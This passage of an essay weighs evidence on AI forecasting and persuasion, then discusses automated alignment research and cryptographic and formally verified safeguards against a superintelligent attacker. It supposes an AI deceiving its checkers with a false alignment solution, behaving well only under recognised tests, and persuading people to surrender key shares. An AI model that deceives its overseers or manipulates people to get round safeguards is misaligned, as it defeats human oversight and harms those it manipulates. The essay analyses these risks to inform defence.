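Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the limit of how well either can be done. The prediction is partly testable. If they are right, that limit would protect people from being outmatched by AI in two activities that matter a great deal in a conflict.

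AI has since caught up in forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on its set of questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, cautions that the tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

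Equal performance is consistent with the prediction, but we would see it both if people and AI were near the limit and if AI were passing the human level on its way up. One reason to suspect the second, given in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, is that the systems still have flaws that look easy to fix, such as being unable to open some web pages. Results from human forecasters also suggest that skill helps in predicting events fairly far ahead. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days ahead.

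Planning requires conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if someone takes a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, in a test about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. The tournament results are therefore weaker evidence about an AI's ability to plan than they seem.

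The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The AI's advantage seemed to come from presenting more information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

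Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that donations are a poor test of persuasion, because people often give to charity willingly. Persuading someone to give up a password or ignore an alarm may be much harder. But they also thought that speed gives machines a decisive advantage in only a few real-world activities, and text-based persuasion now seems to be one of those few.

### Solving intelligence to solve everything else

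Hassabis has described DeepMind's aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Taken literally, this aim depends on the universal claim. It also depends on the bottleneck claim, because a solution that requires decades of experiments would not arrive soon. In his lectures, however, Hassabis has said that AI is suited to a narrower set of problems, those with a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein structure prediction met these conditions, but ending a civil war does not, because the two sides disagree about what would count as success and nobody can simulate the outcome accurately.

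The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, criticizes both the hope and the fear in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that technology leaders reduce complicated problems to technological ones and present their companies' growth as a moral duty. He also doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that machines can keep increasing, and he points out that exponential trends end.

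Becker's objection is strong against the promise that AI will solve everything. Engineers already know many ways to reduce carbon emissions, for example, and much of the remaining disagreement is about who should pay. A superintelligence might suggest a fairer bargain or a cheaper technology, but governments would still have to accept it. The objection is weaker against the argument that AI is dangerous, because an AI would not have to improve forever to surpass people, and a belief isn't false just because someone profits from it.

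### Asking AI to solve alignment

Some researchers hope that AI can also remove the danger by solving alignment. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to help align much more capable systems. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, but researchers elsewhere have kept working on the idea.

The universal claim would undermine this plan as much as support it. A mind that found alignment obvious would also find it obvious how to write a false solution that its makers would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI capable of solving alignment would already be dangerous, so people would have to align it first. The plan can work if an AI becomes good enough at alignment research before it can deceive the people who check its work, or if it doesn't want to deceive them. More intelligence makes both easier, and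 no general argument shows which becomes easy first.

Barak and Edelman see some hope because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Physicists needed generations to discover quantum mechanics, but students can now learn it in a few years. The proof checker Lean can verify a mathematical proof even if people do not trust the AI that wrote it.

Alignment is harder to check. Nobody has a precise mathematical statement of "this system does what its makers intend", so a computer can't fully verify it. A method could pass every test on today's systems and fail on a more capable one that recognizes the tests. AI can still help with smaller tasks whose results people can check, such as finding errors in an experiment. These tasks require much less trust in the AI, but people would have to judge whether the combined results solve the whole problem.

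### Safeguards that rest on hard problems

Cryptography protects messages by making an attacker solve a hard problem while the owner of the key solves an easy one. If P and NP differ, they differ for every possible reasoner, as reggieraye points out in the blog post *Universal Limits on Intelligence*. But a cipher needs a problem that is hard for nearly every key, and nobody has proved that any widely used cipher has one.

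Experts can be wrong about which problems are hard. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for a new encryption standard, in about an hour on a single processor core. Cryptographers had studied the underlying problem for more than ten years, and the attack used a theorem from 1997. A superintelligence might find more such overlooked ideas. One precaution is to encrypt important data twice, with independent keys and methods based on different problems, so that a single discovery does not expose it.

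Some safeguards don't depend on an unproved assumption about hardness. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it, but two together learn nothing about it, so no amount of intelligence can extract the key from two shares. An attacker can still try to persuade people to hand over their shares. If it has a 10 percent chance of persuading each of the five, independently of the others, it has a 0.9 percent chance of getting at least three shares. If it has a 50 percent chance with each person, its chance of getting at least three rises to 50 percent.

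Barak and Edelman suggested that people could use AI to build far more software with formal proofs of security. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the core of an operating system, called seL4, does what its specification says. The proof took about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of code. In a later test, professional hackers who already had access to one part of a helicopter's computer could not use it to take over the flight controls. AI systems that write proofs in Lean could make this kind of work take much less labor, and the same computer-checked proof would hold whether the attacker was a person or a superintelligence.

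A proof that a computer system is secure applies only to a mathematical description of the machine. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read memory they were not supposed to access. A proof that assumed the processor kept that memory private offered no protection against this flaw. A smarter attacker would look for other differences between the description and the real machine, but defenders could use AI to look for them first.

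These safeguards work best for rules that people can state exactly, such as which files a program may read. An AI that advises a government has to communicate with people, and restricting its access to files cannot ensure that its advice is honest.
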